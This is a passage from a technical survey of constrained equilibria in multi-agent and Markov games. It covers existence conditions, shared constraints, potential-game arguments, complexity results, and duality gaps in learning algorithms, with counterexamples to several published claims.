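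A deviation that only just meets a constraint in the limit may be slightly infeasible along the subsequence. The proof then mixes it with a policy that has slack, using a weight that tends to zero. The policy with slack may have to change along the subsequence, so the proof needs a single positive margin that works for all these policies. With two players, one could avoid this requirement by choosing a single policy that is strictly feasible against the opponent's limiting policy. With three or more, the other players' limiting behaviour may be correlated, and the ordinary Slater condition doesn't guarantee such a policy because it covers only opponents who act independently.

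In ARAT games, correlation does not affect expected rewards and costs, so the players do not need the lottery. If each player independently uses its marginal strategy from a weak correlated equilibrium, the result is a stationary constrained Nash equilibrium. This gives a second proof of Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's ARAT theorem for games in which the available actions do not depend on the state.

Results for other forms of correlation may be harder to obtain. Without constraints, researchers have proved that stationary equilibria exist when all players observe a common random signal before each move. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak consider proving this with constraints very challenging, because the usual proofs work state by state or backwards in time, and a bound on an expected total does not split into separate bounds for each state or time step.

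## Constraints that all players share, 2023 to 2026

The Slater condition often fails for shared constraints, because one player may be unable to repair a violation that the others cause. Alatur and colleagues (2023) and Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) tried to prove that equilibria exist without assuming this condition. The 2023 result covers games with a potential function and has a very short proof. The 2026 theorem doesn't require a potential function, but it assumes that the constraints are well-behaved in each player's own strategy. Its proof works for two players who each choose a single number, but the theorem as stated is false when each player has three actions.

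### When no player can restore safety alone

Suppose three cars reach a crossing at the same time, and there is a crash if two or more of them go. All three share the constraint that the probability of a crash must be at most 0.01. If cars 2 and 3 each go with probability 1/2, the probability of a crash is at least 1/4 whatever car 1 does. Car 1's set of feasible responses is then empty, so the existence theorems of Debreu and of Altman and Shwartz do not apply.

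With only two cars, the Slater condition would hold because either car could prevent a crash by waiting. It would also hold if each of the three cars had to limit only its own crashes. The difficulty arises because every player's constraint covers the whole outcome, which is why Jordan and Kamgarpour call Debreu's assumption strong.

The assumption also covers profiles that careful players would never reach. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) uses this fact in cooperative games where safety must hold in every state. Its algorithm maintains a joint safety policy and a set of states that the system never leaves under that policy. The agents look for better policies only among actions that keep the system inside the set. The paper proves that such actions always exist during the search, so agents need not be able to recover from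 arbitrary behaviour by the others.

### Maximising a potential

A potential function Φ changes by exactly as much as the deviating player's reward:

uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) = Φ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Φ(x) for every player i, profile x and strategy yᵢ.

If all players have the same reward, that reward is a potential. A potential can also exist when the players' interests differ. For example, if each car earns 1 for going and 0 for waiting, the sum of the three cars' probabilities of going is a potential, because a car that changes its own probability changes its expected reward and the sum by the same amount.

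Let K be the set of profiles that satisfy the shared constraints. Alatur and colleagues prove that any profile x* that maximises the potential Φ over K is a constrained Nash equilibrium. If player i makes a feasible deviation from x*, the new profile is also in K because the constraints are shared, so its potential is no higher than that of x*. By the definition of Φ, player i's reward is no higher either.

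Φ has a maximiser on K whenever K is non-empty and compact and Φ is continuous. In a finite constrained Markov game with stationary policies, discounted costs and rewards are continuous, so a maximiser exists if some stationary profile satisfies the constraints. K need not be convex, and players may have no feasible response to profiles outside K. As before, allowing deviations with memory does not change the result.

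At the crossing, the potential is highest when one car always goes and the other two each go with probability 1 − √0.99, or about 0.005. This is an equilibrium because the constraint is tight, so neither of those two can go more often. In another equilibrium, each car goes with probability 0.059. On average, 1.01 cars go in the first equilibrium and 0.18 in the second. The argument guarantees that maximisers of the potential are equilibria, but players can end up at other equilibria that are much worse.

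If the potential is bounded but has no maximiser, any feasible profile whose potential is within ε of the supremum is an ε-equilibrium, by the same argument. The profile satisfies the constraints exactly.

The proof fails when each player has their own constraint. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's game without an equilibrium, each player wants a small number but needs the other's to be at least 1/2. The sum of the rewards, −x₁ − x₂, is a potential, and its maximiser over the feasible profiles is (1/2, 1/2). This profile is not an equilibrium because player 1 may drop to 0, which violates player 2's constraint but not player 1's own.

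Most Markov games have no potential. A Markov game has one if the players have the same reward, or if their actions do not affect the transitions and the one-shot game in each state has a potential. When actions do affect transitions, a potential in each state does not guarantee one for the whole game, because a deviation also changes how often the game visits states where the other players' choices help or hurt the deviator.

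### Convexity in each player's own strategy

Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem concerns one-shot games without a potential. Write the shared constraints as gⱼ(x) ≤ 0. The theorem assumes that

- each player's strategy set is compact and convex, and rewards and constraint functions are continuous
- when the others' strategies are fixed, player i's reward is concave and every gⱼ is convex in xᵢ
- at every feasible profile, each player i has a direction δᵢ with δᵢ · ∇ᵢgⱼ(x) < 0 for every constraint that holds with equality.

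The last assumption, a constraint qualification, is that each player could loosen all the tight constraints at once by changing its own strategy, at least if the edges of its strategy set are ignored. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium whenever K is non-empty.

Rosen's theorem requires K to be convex as a set of whole profiles. In 2025, Bongarti and Hintermüller showed that convexity of the constraint maps' graphs can replace lower semicontinuity in existence proofs. With shared constraints, each of these graphs is K, up to the order of the players, so this condition also requires K to be convex.

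Jordan and Kamgarpour illustrate the gap with two players who choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, subject to

1/111 ≤ (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) ≤ 1/11.

If x₁ and x₂ are the players' probabilities of choosing action A over action B, the players choose the same action with probability 1/2 + 2(x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), so the constraint requires them to match between 51.8 and 68.2 per cent of the time. If player 1 chooses A with probability 1/2, they match half the time whatever player 2 does, so player 2 has no feasible response and Debreu's theorem does not apply. Rosen's theorem does not apply either, because K consists of two separate curved bands, one where both players favour A and one where both favour B.

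Suppose player 1 wants to choose A as often as possible and player 2 as rarely as possible. One equilibrium is (1, 0.518), where player 2 cannot lower its probability of choosing A without making matches too rare. The other is (0.482, 0), where the same limit stops player 1 from raising its probability. Player 1 prefers the first equilibrium and player 2 the second, but neither can move the game to the other band alone.

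### Contractible pieces

The proof works with one connected piece of K at a time and requires that piece to be contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a single point while staying inside its original shape. Every convex set is contractible, because all its points can move in straight lines to a chosen one. A crescent is also contractible, although it is not convex. A ring is not contractible, because shrinking it to a point would require tearing it or crossing the hole.

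Edward Begle's 1950 fixed-point theorem, which builds on work by Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery, replaces Kakutani's. It guarantees that a continuous map from a compact contractible set to itself has a fixed point if small parts of the set are also contractible.

When two players each choose one number, each piece of K is the region between a lower and an upper curve. The values of x₁ in a piece form an interval because the piece is connected. For each of these values, player 2's feasible responses form an interval because the constraints are convex in x₂. The constraint qualification ensures that the curves do not jump.

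This region can be contracted to a point in two steps, both of which stay inside it. Every point first moves vertically to the midpoint between the two curves. The points then slide along the curve of midpoints until x₁ reaches the centre of its interval.

### Best replies in turn

Simultaneous best replies can lead out of K, as they do from (1/2, 1/2) in the pq game, where pq may not exceed 1/2. Jordan and Kamgarpour let the players reply in turn. From (1/2, 1/2), player 1 raises p to 1, and player 2 replies by keeping q at 1/2. Each move is feasible given the other player's current strategy, so the profile stays in K. It also stays in the same piece of K, because the whole line segment from the old strategy to the new one is feasible.

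At a fixed point of this map, no player changes strategy. Player 2 moves after player 1 but changes only x₂, so any change to x₁ would remain at the end of the round. Since the round ends at the profile where it started, neither player changed strategy. The same reasoning works for any number of players.

When players reply in turn, each must have a single best reply. If player 1 had several, player 2's replies to them could trace out a curve, and the sets of possible results would then lack the convexity that Kakutani's theorem requires. The proof therefore subtracts ε‖xᵢ‖² from each player's reward, which makes the best reply unique. With this change, player 1's unconstrained best reply to q in the pq game is (3q − 1)/(2ε), cut off at 0 and 1, so the jump at q = 1/3 becomes a steep but continuous slope. As ε tends to zero, the equilibria of the modified games have a limit point, which is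 an equilibrium of the original game by the closed-graph argument.

The fixed point lies in whichever connected piece of K the proof started with. No feasible deviation from it can reach another piece, so it is an equilibrium of the whole game. Where the proof is valid, every connected piece of K therefore contains at least one equilibrium.

### What the constraint qualification prevents

Jordan and Kamgarpour's other example uses the constraint (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) ≥ 0, which appeared earlier as a case where the Slater condition fails. It requires the players to match at least half the time, so K consists of two squares that touch at (1/2, 1/2). Both players receive x₁(1 − x₂). Player 1's best reply is 1/2 when x₂ is slightly below 1/2, and jumps to 1 when x₂ reaches 1/2. The qualification fails at x₂ = 1/2 because x₁ no longer affects the constraint. The map of successive best replies is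 then discontinuous, so the fixed-point theorem does not apply.

The paper mistakenly states that this game has no equilibrium. Both (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 0) are equilibria. At (1, 1/2), player 1 already has the highest possible number, and player 2 may not go below 1/2. At (1/2, 0), player 2 already has the lowest possible number, and player 1 may not go above 1/2. Both profiles maximise the common reward over K, so they are exactly the equilibria that the potential argument predicts.

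Every game on this region has an equilibrium if the rewards are continuous and concave in each player's own number. By Rosen's theorem, the game confined to either square has an equilibrium. If that equilibrium is not the shared corner, it is also an equilibrium of the full game, because concavity rules out gains from moving into the other square. If the corner is the equilibrium of both confined games, no player gains by moving from it in either direction, so it is an equilibrium of the full game.

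### A shared constraint without an equilibrium

Jordan and Kamgarpour say in the summary published with their ICML 2026 paper that a stable outcome always exists in the games they study. The following game satisfies all their assumptions but has no stable outcome.

Two players each choose one of three positions on a circle, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with 0 following 2. Player 1 earns 1 if both choose the same position. Player 2 earns 1 if it is one step ahead of player 1. The players share the constraint that player 2 be one step behind player 1 with probability at most 0.1. Always choosing position 0 satisfies the constraint strictly if both players do it, since the probability is then zero.

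Without the constraint, player 1 chases player 2 around the circle, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each position with probability 1/3. Player 2 is then one step behind player 1 a third of the time, so the constraint rules out this equilibrium.

To see that no other equilibrium replaces it, suppose first that player 2 never uses some position, say 0. Player 1 then earns nothing at position 0. At position 1, player 1 loses only when player 2 is one step behind, at 0, which never happens. So if player 2 sometimes uses position 1, player 1 does better at 1 than at 0. If player 2 uses only position 2, player 1 does best by matching it. Either way, player 1 does not use position 0.

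Similarly, if player 1 never uses position 0, player 2 never uses position 1, because it would earn nothing there and has a better position with no penalty. Each unused position leads to another in this way until player 2 uses none, which is impossible. Both players must therefore use all three positions in an equilibrium.

Write y₀, y₁ and y₂ for player 2's probabilities. Player 1 uses every position only if all three are equally good once the constraint has a price λ ≥ 0. This means that yₖ − λyₖ₋₁ is the same for every k, counting round the circle. If yₖ is the largest probability, then

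yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + λ(yₖ − yₖ₋₁) ≥ yₖ,

so yₖ₊₁ is equally large, and so is the one after it. All three are therefore 1/3. Player 2 is then one step behind with probability 1/3 whatever player 1 does, which violates the constraint. The same argument works for any threshold below 1/3.

The assumptions hold. Rewards and costs are linear in each player's own probabilities. A player can change the cost by shifting its own probabilities unless the other player mixes evenly, which never happens in a feasible profile.

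The proof fails because K has a hole. Player 1 has a feasible response only if player 2 gives some position a probability of at most 0.1, which excludes a region around the centre of the triangle of player 2's mixed strategies. The players can move around this hole without violating the constraint. They start with both at 0, then player 2 moves to 1, then player 1 moves to 1, and so on back to the start. This loop cannot be shrunk to a point within K, because at some stage it would have to pass through the even mix at the centre.

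In their published argument, Jordan and Kamgarpour move each player once to the centroid of its feasible responses and conclude that only one point remains. The three positions are interchangeable under rotation, so a single remaining point would have to be the even mix, which is infeasible. This cannot happen when x₁ is a single number, because the values of x₁ in a connected piece form an interval, which has no hole.

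A natural repair is to require that the direction δᵢ in the qualification stay within player i's strategy set. A small step along δᵢ would then satisfy every constraint strictly, so the player would still have a feasible response if the others changed their strategies slightly. The set of the others' strategies that allow a feasible response would thus have no boundary within X₋ᵢ and, since X₋ᵢ is connected, would be all of X₋ᵢ. The repaired qualification therefore implies the Slater condition, and Debreu's theorem already covers the game. The repaired qualification would also exclude the example with the two bands, where at (0.518, 1) player 2 could loosen the tight constraint only by raising x₂ above 1.

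### Markov games

If the players face the three-position game at every step in a single state, it becomes a constrained Markov game with no stationary constrained equilibrium. So in finite Markov games with shared constraints, a feasible stationary profile does not guarantee that a stationary constrained equilibrium exists, even if the profile leaves slack in the constraints.

In games with several states, convexity in each player's own strategy usually fails too, because rewards need not be concave in a player's policy and the player's feasible policies need not form a convex set. A deviation could then jump from one connected piece of the feasible set to another, which the proof excludes. Jordan and Kamgarpour list Markov games as future work.

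Occupation measures restore convexity for one player at a time, but the set of measures available to a player changes with the others' policies, and the theorem assumes fixed strategy sets. The sets are fixed, and the game has the required form, if each player controls only its own state. This also holds if one player controls all the transitions, provided that player chooses occupation measures and the others choose policies. Even then, strategies usually have more than one dimension, so the existence of an equilibrium does not follow without a potential, the Slater condition or some other structure.

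Treating all players as one decision-maker does not solve the problem either, because the joint measures that independent policies produce do not form a convex set. In the pq game, Alatur and colleagues' dual problem has value 3.5, while independent players can earn at most 3.09. A common lottery that picks "both action 1" or "both action 2" with equal probability achieves 3.5 at an expected cost of 1/2. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) similarly note in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that a shared constraint leaves no obvious way to split the joint problem into one convex problem per player.

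### General utilities and penalties

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) proves that equilibria exist even though utilities need not be concave in policies, but it does not include constraints. It studies Markov games in which a player's utility may be any differentiable function that is concave in the players' occupation measures, such as one that rewards exploring many states or imitating an expert.

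They show that, if the game visits every state, a player's largest possible gain from deviating is at most a constant times the largest first-order improvement available in its policy set. A player with no first-order improvement therefore has no profitable deviation, even though its utility is not concave in its policy. They then define a map that moves each player's policy a small step along the gradient of that player's utility and projects the result back onto the set of policies. This map is continuous and the policy set is convex, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the map leaves some profile unchanged. No player has a first-order improvement at that profile, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

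With constraints, the projection would have to be onto a feasible set that can be non-convex and can change with the other players' policies. One alternative is to replace the constraint by a penalty. Give each player the utility

Rᵢ(π) − M · max(0, C(π) − κ),

where C is the shared cost, κ its threshold and M the size of the penalty. This utility is continuous and concave in player i's occupation measure when the others' policies are fixed. It has a kink at the threshold, so Barakat and colleagues' theorem does not cover it. An earlier theorem, which they credit to Ian Gemp and coauthors (2025), requires only continuity and concavity. That proof uses Debreu's original theorem with contractible sets, and it gives the penalised game an equilibrium.

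The Slater condition makes this equilibrium feasible if M is large enough. Suppose each player can always achieve a slack of at least ε, and all rewards lie between −b and b. If a profile exceeds the threshold by v, player i can mix its occupation measure with that of a policy with slack ε, with weight v/(v + ε) on the latter. This brings the cost down to κ, which removes a penalty of Mv, and lowers the reward by at most 2bv/(v + ε). With M = 2b/ε, the player gains, so no equilibrium of the penalised game can violate the constraint. Since the penalty is zero at every feasible profile, an equilibrium of the penalised game is also a constrained Nash equilibrium.

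In the three-position game, no penalty M is large enough to stop the infeasible even mix from being an equilibrium. When both players mix evenly, player 2 is one step behind a third of the time, and neither player can change that probability alone, so each incurs the same expected penalty whatever it does.

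## Computing and learning constrained equilibria

Checking whether a stationary profile is a constrained Nash equilibrium takes one linear program per player, but finding an equilibrium is hard in general. Most methods with a proven running time apply only to potential games with shared constraints, where players can start from a feasible profile and improve it step by step.

Singh and Hemachandra's 2012 program minimises the sum of two players' duality gaps. A player's duality gap is at least its best feasible gain, because the dual value is an upper bound on the best feasible reward. Any point where the sum is at most ε is therefore an ε-equilibrium. The difficulty is that a solver may stop at a local minimum where the sum is, say, 0.3, with no indication of where to look next.

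### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

NP-hardness, the usual measure of difficulty, fits poorly when a theorem already guarantees a solution, so complexity theorists use the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Its standard problem, END-OF-THE-LINE, concerns a directed graph whose vertices are all the strings of n bits. Two short programs compute each vertex's successor and predecessor, and no vertex has more than one of each. Given a vertex where a line starts, the task is to find another vertex where a line starts or ends. One must exist because a line that starts in a finite graph has to end. Following the line leads to its end, but may take about 2ⁿ steps.

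PPAD is the class of problems that reduce efficiently to END-OF-THE-LINE, and PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. An ordinary game is a constrained game whose thresholds never bind, so finding a constrained Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as finding an ordinary one.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that an approximate version of the problem is no harder in one-shot games where every player always has a feasible response. They loosen every threshold by a small ν, both for the profile and for deviations, and allow gains of up to ε from deviating. The looser thresholds give each feasible response some slack, so an equilibrium exists even in games like the xy game with threshold 0. It is an approximate equilibrium of the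 original game because it may exceed the original thresholds by ν.

### Finding a feasible profile

Methods that improve a feasible profile must start from one. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite Witsenhausen's 1986 result that finding a feasible profile is NP-hard, even with two players and constraints that are linear in each player's own strategy.

The maximum-cut problem shows why. Take a network of points joined by links. Player 1 assigns a number xₐ between −1 and 1 to each point a, and player 2 assigns a number yₐ in the same range. They share the constraint

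Σ (xₐ − x_b)(yₐ − y_b) ≥ 4k,

where the sum runs over all links between points a and b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum reaches its maximum at a profile where both players choose the same numbers, all equal to −1 or 1. Each link between points with opposite signs then contributes 4, and the other links contribute nothing. A feasible profile therefore exists exactly when one can split the points into two groups with at least k links between them. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard.

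A single shared bound on an expected cost in a Markov game is easier to satisfy. Alatur and colleagues treat all the agents as one decision-maker that minimises the cost. This problem has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic and can therefore be split into a separate policy for each agent. If the minimum cost exceeds the bound, no feasible policy exists.

### Correlated equilibria under constraints

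In games without constraints, correlated equilibria avoid the computational hardness of Nash equilibria. A linear program can find one because the equilibrium conditions are linear in the probabilities with which a mediator recommends each joint action. In the constrained version, the mediator's distribution must satisfy every player's constraints, and players may deviate only in ways that satisfy their own constraints.

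Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, prove that constraints can create correlated equilibria that the unconstrained game lacks. The pq game has such an equilibrium at (1, 1/2). When told to choose action 1, Player 2 would prefer action 2, but switching would break the shared bound.

*Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example that constraints can also make the set of equilibria non-convex. Two players each choose A or B. Player 1 always earns 0, and player 2 earns 1 if player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. The cost is 1 in that outcome, −1/2 if both choose A, and −1 if player 1 chooses B. The players share the constraint that the expected cost be at most 0.

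In one equilibrium, player 1 always chooses A, and player 2 chooses B a third of the time. The expected cost is exactly 0, so player 2 cannot choose B more often. In another, player 1 always chooses B and player 2 always chooses A. The cost is then −1, and player 2 cannot gain by deviating.

Now suppose the mediator uses each equilibrium half the time. Player 2 earns 1/6 by following the mediator's instructions. If it always chooses B instead, it earns 1/2, and its cost is 1 in the first equilibrium and −1 in the second. The constraint applies only to the average cost, which is 0, so the slack in the second equilibrium makes this deviation feasible.

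Without convexity, a single linear program is not enough. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that when the permitted gain ε must shrink as the number of actions grows, it is NP-hard to find a correlated equilibrium whose value, such as the players' total reward, is within any fixed factor of the best.

They also give an algorithm that is efficient when the numbers of players and constraints are fixed. For fixed Lagrange multipliers on the players' deviations, finding the best equilibrium is a linear program. The Slater condition bounds the multipliers, so the algorithm can solve this program at every point of a fine grid of multipliers and keep the best solution. This solution satisfies the constraints exactly, no player can gain more than ε from a feasible deviation, and its objective value is at least that of the best exact equilibrium.

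Convexity returns if each player's constraints depend only on how often it uses its own actions, and if players choose their deviations before hearing their instructions. Players can then learn an equilibrium separately if each keeps its regret low, meaning that no fixed feasible deviation would have earned it much more. After T rounds, their average joint play is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player can gain at most order 1/√T from a feasible deviation.

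#### Hardness even for a single equilibrium

Bernasconi and colleagues showed in 2025 that finding a constrained correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if it need not be the best one. The constraints therefore remove the computational advantage that correlated equilibria usually have over Nash equilibria.

A two-player zero-sum game illustrates the idea of the proof. The square matrix B gives player 2's payoffs, and player 1 must use each action as often overall as player 2 does. At an equilibrium, let h be these common frequencies and v player 2's expected payoff.

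Player 1 could ignore the mediator and draw its action from h independently. This satisfies its constraint and means paying hᵀBh, so v ≤ hᵀBh. Player 2 has no constraint and could ignore the mediator to play any mixed strategy y, so v ≥ hᵀBy. Together these give

hᵀBh ≥ hᵀBy for every y.

The strategy h is therefore a best reply to itself, and finding such a strategy is PPAD-hard for suitable matrices B. Without the constraint, a linear program would solve the same zero-sum game.

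This does not contradict the efficient grid algorithm, because in the two-player version the number of constraints grows with the number of actions. Another version of the proof fixes the numbers of constraints and actions for each player but lets the number of players grow.

#### Time bounds after October 2026

For a constant tolerance ε and a fixed number of players, the 2024 paper also gives an algorithm that takes about k^(log k) time for k actions. The 2025 paper gives a nearly matching lower bound, assuming the "Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD", under which END-OF-THE-LINE takes exponential time. The better-known Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the logic problem 3-SAT, was refuted by OpenAI in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

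The two hypotheses are connected because one can write the statement "this vertex is another end of a line" as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the size N of the two programs. A 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^o(N) time therefore also solves END-OF-THE-LINE in 2^o(N) time. This disproves the PPAD hypothesis if the hypothesis is that solving END-OF-THE-LINE takes time that grows at least like 2^(cN) for some constant c > 0. A weaker form that lets the exponent be smaller than N by logarithmic factors may survive, depending on how fast one can solve 3-SAT. The lower bound now needs such a weaker assumption, but the PPAD-completeness and NP-hardness results assume neither hypothesis.

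The 2024 paper also uses the 3-SAT hypothesis to argue that finding the best equilibrium cannot be NP-hard for a constant ε. That argument no longer works as written, but NP-hardness would still imply a quasi-polynomial algorithm for every problem in NP, which is a much stronger result than a 2^o(N) algorithm for 3-SAT.

#### The polynomial-time claim of 2022

Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, state that their notion of correlated equilibrium is computable in polynomial time. Their algorithm alternately updates policies and multipliers, and its duality gap and constraint violation shrink as 1/√T in the number of rounds T. A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and one step, so the polynomial-time claim seems to conflict with PPAD-completeness.

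The 2024 paper by Bernasconi and colleagues explains the difference. The 2022 algorithm picks one of several correlated strategies at random, and guarantees only that the best gain from a feasible deviation, averaged over that random choice, is at most slightly above zero. Picking each of the two equilibria in the A and B example with probability 1/2 satisfies this guarantee, even though player 2 can gain 1/3 by deviating from the average of the two.

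Another weakness of the mixture is that, in hard games, some of its strategies must violate the constraints unless PPAD problems are easy. At a feasible strategy, the best feasible gain is never negative, because a player can always leave its behaviour unchanged. If every strategy in the mixture were feasible, an average gain near zero would therefore make at least one of them a near-equilibrium, and checking them all would solve a PPAD-complete problem. At an infeasible strategy, returning to feasibility can lower a player's reward, and these negative gains offset positive ones at other strategies.

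*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) had earlier also combined learning with multipliers. Bernasconi and colleagues object that its method covers only deviations that replace one action with another with certainty, and that there may be no feasible deviation of this kind. For example, a player who must choose action 2 between 40 and 60 per cent of the time cannot switch to playing one action all the time.

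### Why Lagrange multipliers can fail

Multipliers are appealing in potential games because they remove the constraint. Alatur and colleagues show that replacing each player's reward rᵢ with rᵢ − λc, where c is the shared cost, gives an unconstrained potential game. Fast algorithms exist for such games, so one might solve the game for a given λ, raise λ if the cost is too high, lower it if there is slack, and repeat. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that whether such methods converge depends on strong duality, which nobody had formally proved for cooperative teams.

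The pq game is a counterexample. Its Lagrangian is

3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(1/2 − pq).

This is linear in each of p and q when the other is fixed, so its maximum lies at a corner of the square. The value is 3 + λ/2 at (0, 0) and 4 − λ/2 at (1, 1), and the other two corners are always worse than (0, 0). The larger of the two values is smallest at λ = 1, where both are 3.5. But the best feasible pair of independent policies earns only about 3.09.

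At λ = 1, the maximisers are (0, 0), which is feasible and earns 3, and (1, 1), whose constraint value is twice the bound. Neither is the best feasible pair, and the dual problem does not favour (0, 0) over (1, 1).

#### A claim of strong duality

In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025) nevertheless claim strong duality for potential games that satisfy the Slater condition, a class that includes the pq game.

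The two results concern different sets of policies. The proof by Feng and colleagues treats the potential as a linear function of the probabilities of whole histories of play, and assumes that the possible distributions form a convex set. The set is convex if a common lottery may pick the players' actions together, but not if the players must randomise independently, as the paper's own definition of Nash equilibrium requires. With a common lottery, players in the pq game can reach the dual value of 3.5, so the gap disappears.

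Their algorithm starts with λ = 0. In each round it finds a near-equilibrium of the game with rewards rᵢ − λc, then changes λ in proportion to how much the cost exceeds the threshold. After T rounds it returns one of the T profiles at random. They claim that the expected gain from a feasible deviation and the expected violation are both of order ε + 1/√T, and that about ε⁻⁵ samples are enough.

The bound on the violation fails in the pq game. Suppose the algorithm selects (1, 1) whenever that is an equilibrium of the priced game, which it is when λ ≤ 2. The cost there is 1/2 too high, so λ rises until it passes 2. Then the only equilibrium is (0, 0), where the cost is 0, so λ falls. From then on, the profiles alternate between the two corners. Their average cost approaches 1/2, but half of them exceed the cost limit by 1/2. The expected violation of a randomly chosen profile is therefore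 about 1/4, however long the algorithm runs.

The proof goes wrong near the end, where it compares the multipliers with a fixed reference value but then lets that value depend on whether the current profile violates the constraint. In this game, the algorithm produces a common lottery that meets the bound on average. The lottery is a constrained correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

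The paper also gives a useful test of the Slater condition. For each player, the test merges all the others into one opponent who tries to maximise that player's cost, and solves the resulting zero-sum game. If the game's value is below the threshold, the player has a single policy that keeps the cost below the threshold whatever the others do. The test is exact up to numerical error when there are two players. With more, a game may satisfy the condition and still fail the test, because the merged opponent can coordinate its actions in ways that independent players cannot.

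### Coordinate ascent

Alatur and colleagues avoid the duality gap by letting agents take turns. With everyone else's policy fixed, an agent faces a constrained Markov decision process, where strong duality does hold. Their algorithm works as follows:

- Start from a feasible policy for all agents.
- Let each agent compute a feasible reply that is within ε/2 of its best.
- If the largest improvement exceeds ε/2, let that agent switch to its new policy and keep the others unchanged. Otherwise stop.

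Every switch raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the potential can rise by at most nH in total, so the algorithm stops after at most 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents, ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is at most 400 rounds. When the algorithm stops, the policy satisfies the constraints exactly and no agent can gain more than ε, so the policy is an ε-equilibrium.

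This version does not need the Slater condition, so it also works for the three cars at a crossing. But the replies must be exactly feasible, because if an agent's reply slightly exceeded a shared bound, the others might be unable to repair the violation, and the algorithm could get stuck at an infeasible policy.

The algorithm may stop at a poor equilibrium. In the pq game, suppose the players start at (1/2, 1/2). One player raises its probability to 1, which increases the common reward from 2.75 to 3. The algorithm then stops at an end of the curve of equilibria, although the reward is 3.09 in the middle of the curve.

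#### Learning from samples

If the agents do not know the transition probabilities, they can estimate them from samples. The algorithm then returns an ε-equilibrium with high probability, provided the Slater margin ζ is positive. With a simulator that can sample any state and action, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to H⁸/(ε³ζ²), so halving ε requires about 8 times as many samples and halving ζ requires about 4 times as many.

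Without a simulator, the agents have to learn by acting, and they should satisfy the constraint as they learn. For this setting, Alatur and colleagues prove a sample bound proportional to H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²), so halving ε requires about 32 times as many samples. The agents must know a strictly feasible policy, with slack of at least c, for every decision problem they meet. The bounds with and without a simulator both cover a single constraint, because the single-agent methods they use handle only one.

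In one experiment, two agents moved for six steps on a four-by-four grid towards a common target, with an expected collision cost of at most 0.1. Starting from a policy with no collisions, they reached an equilibrium in which they collided once with probability 0.1. One solution of the dual problem made them collide every time. In a second experiment, agents preferred whichever action most others chose. They again started from a strictly feasible policy and ended with one whose cost was close to the threshold.

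### Learning without taking turns

Taking turns requires coordination, which competing firms may be unwilling or unable to arrange. In the method of Jordan and colleagues, all agents update at the same time. Each agent sees the common state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost.

When everyone moves at once, small changes can add up to a large violation. The method therefore keeps each new joint policy close to the current one, π⁽ᵗ⁾. It aims to maximise

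Φ(π) − ‖π − π⁽ᵗ⁾‖²/(2η)

subject to

C(π) + ‖π − π⁽ᵗ⁾‖²/(2η) + β ≤ κ,

where Φ is the potential, C the shared cost and κ its threshold. The number η controls the size of the move, and β > 0 is a safety margin. Neither Φ nor C has a convenient shape, but for small enough η the quadratic terms outweigh their curvature. Each update is then a convex problem with a single solution.

No agent has to know the potential Φ, because the gradient of Φ with respect to an agent's policy equals the gradient of that agent's reward. Each agent changes its policy in the direction that raises its own reward while the estimated cost is low enough, and in the direction that lowers the cost when it is too high. In both cases, the quadratic term pulls the policy back towards the agent's part of π⁽ᵗ⁾.

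With exact gradients, the method needs about ε⁻² updates of π⁽ᵗ⁾, and each update takes about ε⁻² of these smaller moves, for a total of about ε⁻⁴ moves. At least one of the joint policies π⁽ᵗ⁾ is then an ε-equilibrium. If the agents estimate the gradients by playing, the method needs about ε⁻⁷ samples, and the guarantee holds only in expectation. For games without constraints, the best independent method that Jordan and colleagues cite needs about ε^(−4.5) samples.

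The agents must start from a strictly feasible policy, and every update must leave a fixed amount of slack available. The smaller moves within an update may violate the constraint. The agents still need some coordination, because they must all run the same algorithm and use the same random draw to choose which of the smaller moves to keep.

Jordan and colleagues tested the method on two simulated markets. In the first, groups of two, four or eight factories chose between clean and dirty production. Dirty production earned 4 instead of 2 but led to a pollution tax of 4 for everyone at the next step, and a shared constraint set a minimum total output. In the second, small electricity producers chose how much energy to sell under a shared limit on the total. The policies converged in both markets but met the constraints only approximately or on average, so the simulations did not achieve the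 exact feasibility in the theorem.

### The log barrier

For one-shot potential games, Jordan and Kamgarpour have a method in which every joint strategy along the way is feasible. With constraints written as cⱼ(x) ≤ κⱼ, each player adds the same term to its reward:

uᵢ(x) + η Σⱼ log(κⱼ − cⱼ(x)).

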